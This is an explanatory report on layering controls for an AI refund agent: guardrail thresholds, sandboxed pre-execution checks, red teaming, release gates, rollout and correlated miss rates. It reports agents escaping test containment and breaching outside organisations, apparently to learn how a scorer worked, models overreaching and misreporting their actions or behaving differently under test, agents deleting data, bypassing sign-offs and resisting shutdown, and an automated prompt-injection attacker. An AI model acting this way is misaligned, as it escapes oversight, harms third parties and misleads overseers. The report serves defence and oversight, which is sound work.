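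Those scores would not apply to the shop. In *TRACE*, 57% of the prompts were unsafe, and at that rate about 93% of PolyGuard-8B's flags would be correct. If 0.1% of prompts were unsafe and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 1% of its flags would be correct. The benchmark's labels also come mostly from a vote among three other models, so a guardrail model that makes the same mistakes as they do scores higher than it should.

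Three of the model families tested can generate explanations for their verdicts, which could help reviewers assess flagged content. These explanations scored at most 15% for overlap with the passages that the benchmark marks as evidence. The scores may be low partly because explanations that paraphrase a passage share few words with it.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to predict when a guardrail is wrong. On unfamiliar data, versions given labelled examples in their prompt were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming the guardrail is always right. The gains were smaller for stronger guardrails, which make fewer errors. An organization could use these predictions to choose which verdicts a person should review.

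### When the model or the traffic changes

A threshold is correct only for the scores that a team used to set it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens when a developer updates the main model but keeps the old probe and threshold. The updated model produces different activations, so the scores of harmless cases can shift or spread out.

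Suppose these scores follow a normal curve and the team has set the threshold so that 1% of harmless cases exceed it. If the update raises the average by half a standard deviation, 3.4% will exceed it. If the spread also grows by 20%, the false-alarm rate reaches about 6.4%, even though the guardrail itself hasn't changed. The paper describes a check that needs no new labels. The team keeps the harmless examples from the original calibration, rescores them with the updated model, and uses the mean and standard deviation of the new scores to estimate the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. This check finds only new false alarms, so the team also has to rescore a set of bad cases to find new misses.

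Changes in traffic can also make a guardrail less accurate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that abstain unless they are confident enough to act. In a test on requests to a virtual assistant, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell to 75.3% when 30% of the requests were outside the system's scope. Adjusting for the exact new mix restored it to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of requests.

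Adjusting is harder when the right answers change but the requests look the same, as when the shop shortens its returns period. The incoming tickets don't show the change, so the team needs newly labelled examples. In one test with a change of 5%, new labels restored the share of correct answers to 91.3%, but the system handled only about half as many requests. Monitoring was also slow, and with 2,000 checks it detected a change of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time.

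### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

A classifier that reads only a command's text can miss harmful code that the command runs. A person asked to approve `python3 setup.py` has the same problem, because the command does not show what `setup.py` contains.

*Shall We Approve?*, from Singapore Management University, describes a system called Caper that runs the command first and decides afterwards:

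1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records what happens, while holding the output back from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any secrets the command read.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

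The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each paired with a version whose tool is harmless. With Caper, harm remained in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless versions. When the same approving model saw the conversation but no report of the observed effects, harm remained in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. When the model was asked to predict the effects instead, harm remained in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

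Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval at all. This is not a fair test of the product, because the researchers ran its classifier on an OpenAI model and designed the tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. On a broader benchmark by other researchers, the gap between Caper and auto mode was smaller, with harm in 6.7% and 14.8% of tasks respectively. The study ran each task only once.

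The timing of the check matters too. YoloFS, the staging file system by Zhong and colleagues, shows the agent its changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks, mostly because the agent never undid anything.

The argument for correcting an agent is that the user still wants the task done. In one example, a deployment tool overwrote a source file. Caper undid the change and explained why, and the agent then copied the files itself without damaging anything. With Caper, the agent completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks safely, compared with 17.6% without any approval. Correction also makes false alarms less harmful, because the agent can try again instead of losing the whole task. Some tasks are still lost, however, and on the broader benchmark the share completed safely fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with Caper.

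Letting the agent continue after a block also gives it more chances to do harm. If an agent tries three routes to the same bad result, and each has an independent 17% chance of passing the classifier, at least one will pass about 43% of the time. The real figure may be lower because the classifier will often block related attempts together, but the added risk is a reason to limit the number of blocks before a person takes over.

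Caper, like staging, cannot undo a payment or an email, and a malicious program might detect the test environment and do nothing harmful until it runs outside it. The shop could still use the idea if its payment service offers a preview. The classifier would then read the name on the account and the total already refunded on the order before any money moved. If the name was wrong, the agent could correct the account and try again.

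## Where each control fits in the life of a deployment

The shop can use a payment preview only if somebody asks for one while the refund tool is being designed. Other controls also depend on earlier decisions. A supervisor can refuse a call only if the software pauses it, and a guardrail needs access to the order to compare a refund with it. The table follows the support agent from its design to its first serious incident. It shows one workable way to divide the decisions in a shop of this size, though other companies might divide them differently.

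| Stage | Control that acts | Evidence it needs | What it passes on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Deny, allow and ask lists | Damage each action could do, and whether staff can undo it | Written limits for each tool | Head of customer service |
| Building | Fixed rules, approval checkpoint, classifier | Calls that each rule should block or allow | A working version and a list of its parts | Lead engineer |
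| Testing | Red teaming and replay of old tickets | Harm list, mock refund tool | Findings and failure rates | Test lead |
| Release | Release gate | Test results against criteria set beforehand | An approval with an expiry date, or a list of blocking problems | Two named approvers |
| Staged rollout | All the operating controls, on a few tickets | Errors and false alarms in real traffic | A decision to expand, wait or go back | Operations manager |
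| Operation | Approval checkpoint and guardrails | Each proposed action and its context | Flags, refusals and near misses | Supervisor or software, case by case |
| Change | Release gate again | What changed, and the repeated tests | A new approval | The same approvers |
| Incident | Off switch, then the release gate | Records of what the agent did | New test cases and repaired rules | Staff on duty stop the agent; the approvers restart it |

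### Design and building

At the design stage, the shop decides which tools the agent will have. The head of customer service, who is responsible for wrong refunds, reviews the proposed actions with the engineers. If nobody can say why the agent should be able to change a customer's email address, the engineers leave that tool out, and no later control has to guard against its misuse. A payments investigator could join the meeting and spend an afternoon red teaming the design on paper, asking how a thief would use each tool.

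The engineers then turn the limits into software. For every rule, they write example calls that it must block or allow, and they run these examples whenever they change the code. The lead engineer can decide whether the rule for refunds above $200 works, but customer service has to decide whether $200 is the right threshold. The engineers also list the exact model version, instructions, tools, policy documents and classifier thresholds, because the approvers will approve only that combination.

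### When testing comes last

Red teamers should get a version to test while the engineers can still change it, but they often get it much later. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that started after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Ren and colleagues call red teaming in this position "the Last Pass".

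Problems found at that point are expensive to fix, and the people who have to pay for the fixes usually want to launch. On the fifth day of an exercise, one participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win, to avoid trouble later. Another participant's team found a way into the systems behind a weather-prediction product. The defenders could not fix the weakness, which was in the system's architecture, and managers told the testers to stop.

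Suppose the shop's red team discovers a week before launch that the refund tool accepts any account number. A payment key that can refund only the original card would solve the problem, but the payment company needs six weeks to supply one. The project manager might settle for adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, which the model can fail to follow. If the payments investigator had raised the problem at the design meeting, the shop could have ordered the key then.

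Seventeen interviews can show how this pressure arises but not how common it is. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and referrals. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and five were university researchers.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, but one participant they interviewed said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. The shop could therefore have its own staff test early versions alongside the engineers, then bring in outsiders to test the finished version. The outsiders should report to the approvers, since a project manager with a launch date has a reason to play down what they find.

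### Containing the tests

A red team encourages an agent to misbehave, so a gap in the test environment's isolation can let the agent damage real systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed other companies' platforms.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports the best-known case, in which two OpenAI models escaped containment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them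 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, which would mean the evaluation gave them a reason to break out.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Training runs carry the same risk. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September during a training run meant to be offline. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

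Most of this information comes from the companies, and it covers only the incidents they noticed. It still shows that even well-funded developers can be wrong about whether a test is isolated.

The UK AI Security Institute used simulated targets to test whether GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, would carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. The model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, but the attacks reached no real system. The shop can do something similar with invented customers, a mail server that delivers nothing, and a mock refund tool with no working payment key. Before the agent starts, an engineer should try to send a real email and issue a real refund from inside the test environment, and the test should begin only if both attempts fail.

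### The release gate

The release gate brings the test evidence to people who can say no. They should set the criteria before they see any results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a disappointing figure is good enough. The shop's criteria might be:

- No misdirected refund among 3,000 replayed tickets.
- No attack in the held-out set that moves money or reveals personal data.
- Guardrails that block at most 1% of last year's legitimate refunds.
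- A rehearsed way to switch the agent off and return to the previous process.
- No open finding that could send money or personal data to the wrong person.

An open finding is a problem that the testers have reported but nobody has fixed. The approvers can require a repair, or accept the risk if the harm is small. Reclassifying a finding as an accepted risk is also the easiest way to get through a gate without repairing anything, so the record should show who accepted the risk and why.

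The approvers should be named individuals whose pay does not depend on the launch date. They might be the head of payments and the person responsible for customer data. If a committee approves the release, each member can assume that another has read the test report.

Fixed criteria can also narrow the testing. One of Ren and colleagues' participants tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, a method that would miss a harmful answer phrased in ordinary words. An engineer at an online retailer told the researchers that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would pursue only the worst. The shop's approvers should therefore be free to refuse a version even if it meets every criterion.

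### SAGE, a proposed design

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes a gate that software can enforce. The engineers produce a release manifest, a record that identifies the exact model, instructions, tools and routing. It also lists the test results, risk limits, accepted risks, open findings, approvers' roles and expiry date. Independent security and safety approvers sign it digitally. A version can go live only if

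valid signatures ∧ not expired ∧ no blocking findings ∧ all readiness checks passed ∧ (q_d ≤ β_d for every risk area d)

where ∧ means "and", q_d is the measured risk in an area such as fraud or cyberattacks, and β_d is the limit for that area. The readiness checks cover access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval. Because every condition has to hold, an excellent result on fraud cannot make up for a poor one on cyberattacks. Eslamimehr proves that a new blocking finding or an expired approval can never make an ineligible version eligible, which follows directly from joining the conditions with "and".

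The design also separates the power to restrict a system from the power to release it. While a version is live, the control software may lower its limits, disable tools or restore an earlier approved version, but it may not change the thresholds or approve anything.

Eslamimehr tested only parts of this. A verification program checked a simplified model of the lifecycle with eight states and eleven transitions. In the model, no version goes live without meeting every condition, a breach always leads to containment or rollback, and expiry or a material change takes the version out of service. This shows that the rules are consistent, but not that a company's software and staff would follow them.

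The other test sent 84 prompts to each of ten GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The 840 calls produced 794 responses. Judge models attempted 1,588 ratings but completed 449, and fewer than half of the responses received any rating. The average score for harmful compliance was at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each prompt got a single reply and the models had no tools, so the test is a poor guide to how an agent would behave.

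The signing, monitoring and rollback services exist only as specifications. Eslamimehr does not claim that anyone has deployed them, so SAGE is a useful checklist for a gate but provides no evidence that such a gate reduces failures.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October for complex tasks with little human help. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). Free Press Journal adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, mentioned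 to the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper did not identify the evaluations.

Both faults would weaken other controls. Overreach gives guardrails and reviewers more bad actions to catch, and supervisors who rely on an agent's false account of its work will make worse decisions. According to Mint, one improvement was that the model was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An average of all the test scores might have hidden the problem, which is a reason to set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

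OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted which requests the model refuses.

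Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 failed. The system card compares GPT-6.2 with the older GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1. But none of these accounts gives a passing threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or OpenAI lowered it. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the test results at the checkpoint will make it look safer than it is.

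The decision shows that test results can stop a commercially important release, even just before the company's developer conference, but one case is not enough to tell how many unsafe versions are still released.

### Staged rollout and operation

After approval, the shop could first let the agent draft replies and refund requests that staff send themselves, then give it 1% of tickets, then 10%. At 1%, the agent takes about 100 actions a day. If it makes one serious error per 1,000 actions, it has about an even chance of getting through the first week without one. The 3,000 actions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error would take 30 days at 1% and three days at 10%.

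A small rollout is better at limiting the damage from rare errors than at finding them. It quickly reveals common problems, such as a classifier that blocks every customer with a hyphenated surname or a queue too long for the supervisor to handle. The operations manager decides when to expand the rollout, using limits that the approvers set at the gate. For example, one misdirected refund might halt the expansion until someone finds the cause.

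In full operation, the guardrails and the approval checkpoint act on one case at a time, so somebody also has to watch the totals. Refunds to new cards could double in a day while each one looks reasonable alone. SAGE has a graded series of responses the shop could adapt. The operations manager could lower the limit for unapproved refunds from $200 to $50, then disable refunds to new cards, then return all refunds to staff. These steps make an early response more likely, because a manager who can only switch the agent off will hesitate over an ambiguous warning.

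### After a change

When any part of the approved combination changes, the right tests to repeat depend on which part it was:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any behaviour, including how often the guardrails raise false alarms | Everything |
| Reworded instructions | Replies and actions on unrelated tickets | Replayed tickets and earlier attacks |
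| New tool for issuing gift cards | A way around the refund limit | Fixed rules, and new attacks on that tool |
| Returns period cut from 30 days to 14 | Replies that still promise 30 days | Policy questions, with new correct answers |

The last change involves no new code, so a team that monitors only its software could miss it. An organization that uses a supplier's model also needs a fixed version or at least advance notice of updates. Otherwise its approval can remain in force after the model has changed.

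If every corrected spelling mistake required a full set of tests, staff would be tempted to describe larger changes as minor. Somebody other than the author of a change should therefore decide how much testing it needs. The shop can also let staff tighten a limit immediately but require a new approval before anyone loosens it. A tighter limit may delay honest customers, but it is easier to reverse than a payment to a thief.

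The expiry date accounts for changes that nobody at the shop made. Customers ask for different things after Christmas, and thieves share methods that did not exist when the red team tested the agent. When the approval expires, the approvers need recent evidence to renew it, even if the agent has not changed.

### After an incident

If a customer reports that the agent sent her refund to a stranger, the staff member on duty should be able to disable the refund tool without asking anyone. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after its agent got out of the offline environment, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. The support agent would take more than 1,000 actions in that time if its 10,000 daily actions were spread evenly over 24 hours. The shop should therefore rehearse the shutdown and measure how long it takes from the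 first alert.

The staff then save the agent's inputs, tool calls and approvals, look for other affected customers, and try to recover the money. The engineers find the cause and propose a fix. The approvers decide when the agent can issue refunds again, since the person who stopped it may be under pressure to restart it quickly.

### From findings to tests and rules

Engineers should turn each incident into a test case. They remove the customer's personal details and write several variants with different names, amounts and wording. They then add the variants to the regression tests, which they rerun after every change to check that old failures have not returned.

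Red-team findings follow the same route. When a finding has a clear boundary, such as a refund to a card that wasn't used for the purchase, it should also become a fixed rule. Each new rule also needs some legitimate cases in the regression tests. The shop still needs a fresh held-out set to test against unfamiliar attacks.

Reviewers check the refunds that the guardrail flags, and their decisions show the team which flags were false alarms. To find errors the guardrail missed, the shop could add 20 randomly chosen unflagged refunds to the review queue each day, although finding many would take months if such errors are rare.

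Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measured a system that turns red-team findings into a guardrail. Their automated attacker, TrajRed, writes prompt injections for agents working on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that Sharma and colleagues also used. Most automated attackers learn only whether an attack succeeded. TrajRed also learns how far it got:

progress = M / K

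K is the number of tool calls in a known harmful sequence, and M is how many of them the agent made in order, starting from the first. In one chat task, the attacker's goal required six calls. A standard attack got the agent through five of them and then failed, so it scored 5/6, or 0.83, instead of zero. The attacker trains on these differences in score and learns which wording takes an agent further.

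The guardrail, TrajGuard, receives summaries of the attacks that got furthest. A model uses them to check text from tools before the agent reads it and each proposed action before it runs. The model scores the risk from 0 to 1, and the software ends the run if the score is 0.75 or above.

| Defence | TrajRed attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 54.0% |
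| Repeated prompt | 31.9% | 42.8% |
| Prompt-injection detector | 6.4% | 27.8% |
| TrajGuard | 0.0% | 52.7% |

The attack rates are averages of four groups of tasks that differ greatly in size. The rates for each group imply about 245 successes in 846 undefended attempts, or 29%. The undefended average is higher, at 41.8%, because it gives extra weight to the small groups in which attacks worked best.

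The zero is less certain than it looks because the 846 attempts consist of 141 combinations of a task and an attacker's goal, each tested with six kinds of attack. If all six attacks on a combination usually had the same result, the 95% upper bound would be about 2%. Zhu and Yang kept these 141 combinations out of TrajGuard's memory, but the memory probably included most of the same goals paired with other tasks, because they divided the data by combination. Attacks with goals that weren't in the memory would be a harder test.

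It is also unclear how much the red-team findings contributed. The check on incoming text stopped every TrajRed attack by itself, and Zhu and Yang do not report how either check performs without the memory of earlier attacks. A model without that memory might have done nearly as well. The protected agent used a small model, Qwen3-4B. The paper gives its success rate on ordinary tasks without a defence as 54.0% in one place and 30.8% in another, and does not explain the difference. Zhu and Yang leave attackers who know about the guardrail to future research.

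### Official guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in 2024 as a voluntary companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. It recommends that organisations set their own minimum thresholds and review them when deciding whether to deploy a system, which amounts to a release gate. It also recommends red teaming and other tests before deployment, monitoring afterwards, and procedures for handling and disclosing incidents.

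Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

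These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. For systems that do, Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so regulators and courts may have to decide whether an approval prompt counts as effective oversight if reviewers approve nearly everything.

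## What the controls catch separately and together

An organization that runs all of these controls still needs to know which failures would get past them all, and how much a second control adds to the first. In the table, "prevent" means a control can stop the harm before it happens. "Reveal" means it can show that the failure is possible but cannot stop a particular case. "Neither" means it receives no information that would distinguish the failure from normal work. The entries describe each control at its best, so a control marked "prevent" can still have a high miss rate.

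| Failure | Red teaming | Release gate | Approval prompt | Fixed rule | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content or leaked data in a reply | Reveal | Prevent, if tests found it | Prevent, if staff read drafts | Prevent, for exact strings | Prevent |
| Plausible factual error | Reveal, if testers know the answer | Prevent, if tests found it | Prevent, if the reviewer knows the answer | Prevent, if a record holds the answer | Prevent, if a source document holds the answer |
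| Overreach | Reveal | Prevent, if tests found it | Prevent | Prevent, for actions never allowed | Prevent |
| Honest mistake about consequences | Reveal, if mock tools behave like real ones | Prevent, if tests found it | Prevent, if the prompt shows the effects | Prevent, through narrow access | Prevent, if it receives the relevant facts |
| Prompt injection | Reveal | Prevent, if tests found it | Prevent, if the action looks wrong | Prevent, for tools and destinations off the list | Prevent |
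| Model with an aim of its own | Reveal, unless it behaves better in tests | Prevent, if tests found it | Prevent, if the action looks wrong | Prevent, for actions never allowed | Prevent, if the action looks wrong |
| Permitted action with a bad purpose | Reveal | Neither, if the agent works as designed | Neither, in most cases | Neither | Neither, in most cases |
| Harm built up from harmless steps | Reveal, in long tests | Prevent, if tests found it | Neither, one action at a time | Prevent, if it counts totals | Neither, unless it receives the history |

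A plausible factual error gets past reviewers because nothing about it looks wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an A$440,000 report that Deloitte delivered to an Australian government department. The report contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found them only after publication. Asking several models is a poor substitute for looking the fact up. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

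Suppose a customer whose coffee machine works perfectly claims that it arrived broken. The amount matches the order and the refund goes to the card that paid, so the fixed rules allow it. The supervisor and the classifier read the same convincing story. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Code's auto mode allowed every call they presented when the instruction came in the user's own message. That may suit a tool that works for its user, but the support agent's users are customers, some of whom make fraudulent claims. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrails on a related problem, using 40 scenarios that each place an operation in four authorisation contexts. To detect the false claim about the coffee machine, the shop would need a fact from outside the conversation, such as the customer's five earlier claims for broken machines.

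Harm can also build up through steps that each look reasonable. In one of Wang, Zhu and colleagues' cases, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers talked it into lower prices and free goods until the business went broke. A person reviewing each discount might have approved most of them. A fixed limit on weekly losses would have stopped the agent because it would have applied to the combined loss.

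### Where reported incidents escaped people

Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 incidents involving deployed AI systems from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. Four of the 12 concern what happens after something goes wrong. The researchers also separated cases where a person took part at every step from those where the agent worked on its own between check-ins. One incident can appear in several rows.

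| What happened after the error | Incidents | Person involved at every step | Agent worked between check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo or correct it | 42 | 22 | 20 |

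One undetected error was in a login check written by an agent from the company Lovable. The check's logic was reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A test with one authorized and one unauthorized account would have revealed the flaw before release.

Better monitoring would not have helped with the fastest failures. A Cursor coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, before a person could have read an alert. The agent used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but could also delete production data. The useful controls would have been a narrower token or a checkpoint before the deletion.

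Attempts to intervene can also fail. OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's email despite her attempts to stop it, and an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians to jobs in error while staff tried to shut it down. Even when an intervention succeeds, the harm may be permanent. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, erased an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

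Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe four ways in which an approval step can fail. The agent can skip the step, or the reviewer can stop reading what they are asked to approve. The step can also be missing for the one operation that matters, as when a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request phrased as routine administration. Finally, the agent can inherit the authority of the person the step was meant to check, as when Amazon's Kiro agent used an engineer's elevated access to bypass a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours.

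The counts do not measure how common each failure is, because the databases depend heavily on press reports, which rarely cover errors that a checkpoint stopped. The cases in which agents worked alone are also mostly recent, so comparing the last two columns partly means comparing older products with newer ones.

### When miss rates multiply

Suppose two controls check the same actions, and a bad action goes ahead only if both miss it. The share that gets through is

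P(both miss) = m₁ × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

where m₁ is the first control's miss rate. People often replace the second term with m₂, the second control's ordinary miss rate. That is correct only if the misses are independent, which means that the second control does as well on the first one's misses as on bad actions in general.

Differences in difficulty between cases are enough to stop controls from failing independently. If 80% of bad actions are easy to recognise and each control misses 1% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each control misses half, then each control misses 10.8% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 1.2%, but the real figure is 5.0%, because nearly all the misses come from the hard 20%. This can happen even if the two controls share no code, data or designer.

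Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers, who were shown a dangerous command in one approval prompt per session. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 937 of these commands and the testers refused 143. The classifier blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both controls caught 137 commands and both missed 110.

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
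|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the people and the classifier had missed commands independently, about 100 commands would have got past both (910 × 116 / 1,053), but 110 did. People would also have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught 6, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Adding the people to the classifier therefore raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

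With only six cases, the true catch rate on the classifier's misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and even that range assumes that the sessions were independent. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, so one or two that looked harmless to everyone could account for much of the overlap. More attentive reviewers might also have caught more of what the classifier missed.

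### Shared errors among rules and models

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often guardrails missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. One guardrail was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 7 of the 560, close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 29 misses in common, although independent misses would have produced about 6.

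A pattern rule and a model seem to fail for different reasons, which makes them a better pair than two models. Yang found no sign that their misses were linked but doesn't claim to have shown independence, because joint misses were so rare that the estimates are imprecise. The test also favored the rules, because their developers had written 473 of the 560 bad actions and had used many of the cases to tune or patch the rules. The rules missed 53% of the other 87, which came from an area the rules did not target. No attacker took part, and one who knew the patterns could write commands that avoid them.

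A control's performance alone can be a poor guide to what it adds to other controls. An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rules' miss rate by about a fifth, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The way teams count referrals can also mislead them. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person instead of deciding. Its miss rate is 9.8% if those referrals do not count as catches and 1.4% if they do, which assumes that the reviewer never misses.

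Using judge models from different companies helps less than expected because their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correction for repeated red-team runs also applies to judges. With an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors, the three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Across the leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Smaller open models shared few errors with the leading ones but were much less accurate. A mixed panel of 11 models reached 91.5% by majority vote, below the 93.3%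 of the three leading models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss when nine older models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The models were wrong 9.1% of the time even when all nine agreed. Some of those errors may be defensible, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of generated code in which combining models made failures less correlated but improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict.

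Of these tests, only Yang's involved decisions about agents' actions, so the figures from the others do not transfer to the shop. They do suggest adding a second check that uses different evidence, such as a program that reads the payment records, because a second model reading the same conversation is likely to be misled by the same false story.

### The support agent with several controls

The shop's support agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them seriously wrong. At Anthropic's error rates from March, a classifier would flag about 48 of those actions, of which 8.3 would be seriously wrong. The shop could have a person review every action, have a person review only the flagged ones, or let the classifier block actions without human review.

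The table uses two catch rates for the person. The coding testers caught 13.6%, and the people in Yan's travel simulation who judged every action caught 59.6%. Both rates come from other kinds of work, so the results are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Actions a person reads each day | Serious errors that get through, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Person reads everything, catches 13.6% | 10,000 | 8.6 |
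| Person reads everything, catches 59.6% | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Person decides the flagged actions, catches 13.6% | 48 | 8.9 |
| Person decides the flagged actions, catches 59.6% | 48 | 5.1 |
| Classifier's blocks stand | 0 | 1.7 |

At 30 seconds each, 10,000 actions take 83 hours to read and 48 take 24 minutes. If the reviewer's catch rate stays the same, reading only the flagged actions lets slightly more errors through, because 1.7 of them never reach her. But her catch rate would probably change, because bad actions are more common among the flagged ones. About one flagged action in six is bad, which is closer to Yan's simulation, where seven of 18 were bad, than to the one in 1,000 she would see if she read everything, which resembles the testers' single dangerous command. If she catches 13.6% of errors when reading everything, reading only flagged actions stops more errors once her catch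 rate exceeds 16.4% (13.6% divided by the 83% of errors that reach her).

The last row looks best because nobody can overrule the classifier, but it also blocks 40 legitimate actions a day. A reviewer who catches 59.6% of bad actions would release most of the legitimate ones, along with about 3.4 bad ones. The shop could reduce the number of bad actions released by requiring her to check the order and payment records before releasing an action.

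The shop could also let either the classifier or the person stop an action, with the person reading all 10,000. If she caught 13.6% of the errors the classifier missed, 1.5 errors a day would get through instead of 1.7. If she caught only 5%, as in the tester study, 1.6 would get through. The shop would pay for 83 hours of reading a day to stop one more error every four to twelve days.

If three of the ten errors are refunds larger than the order, adding a fixed rule that rejects such refunds stops all three. If the classifier misses 17% of the other seven, 1.2 errors get past it. If a person then decides which flagged actions to release and stops 59.6% of the errors among them, a total of 3.5 errors get through, down from 5.1 without the rule, because the person cannot release a refund that the rule rejects.

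The rule's benefit again depends on how much it overlaps with the classifier. If the classifier already caught all three oversized refunds, the rule stops nothing new and 1.7 errors still get through. If all the errors the classifier missed were oversized refunds, the rule stops every one. A rule that usually adds nothing can still stop oversized refunds on a day when the classifier fails.

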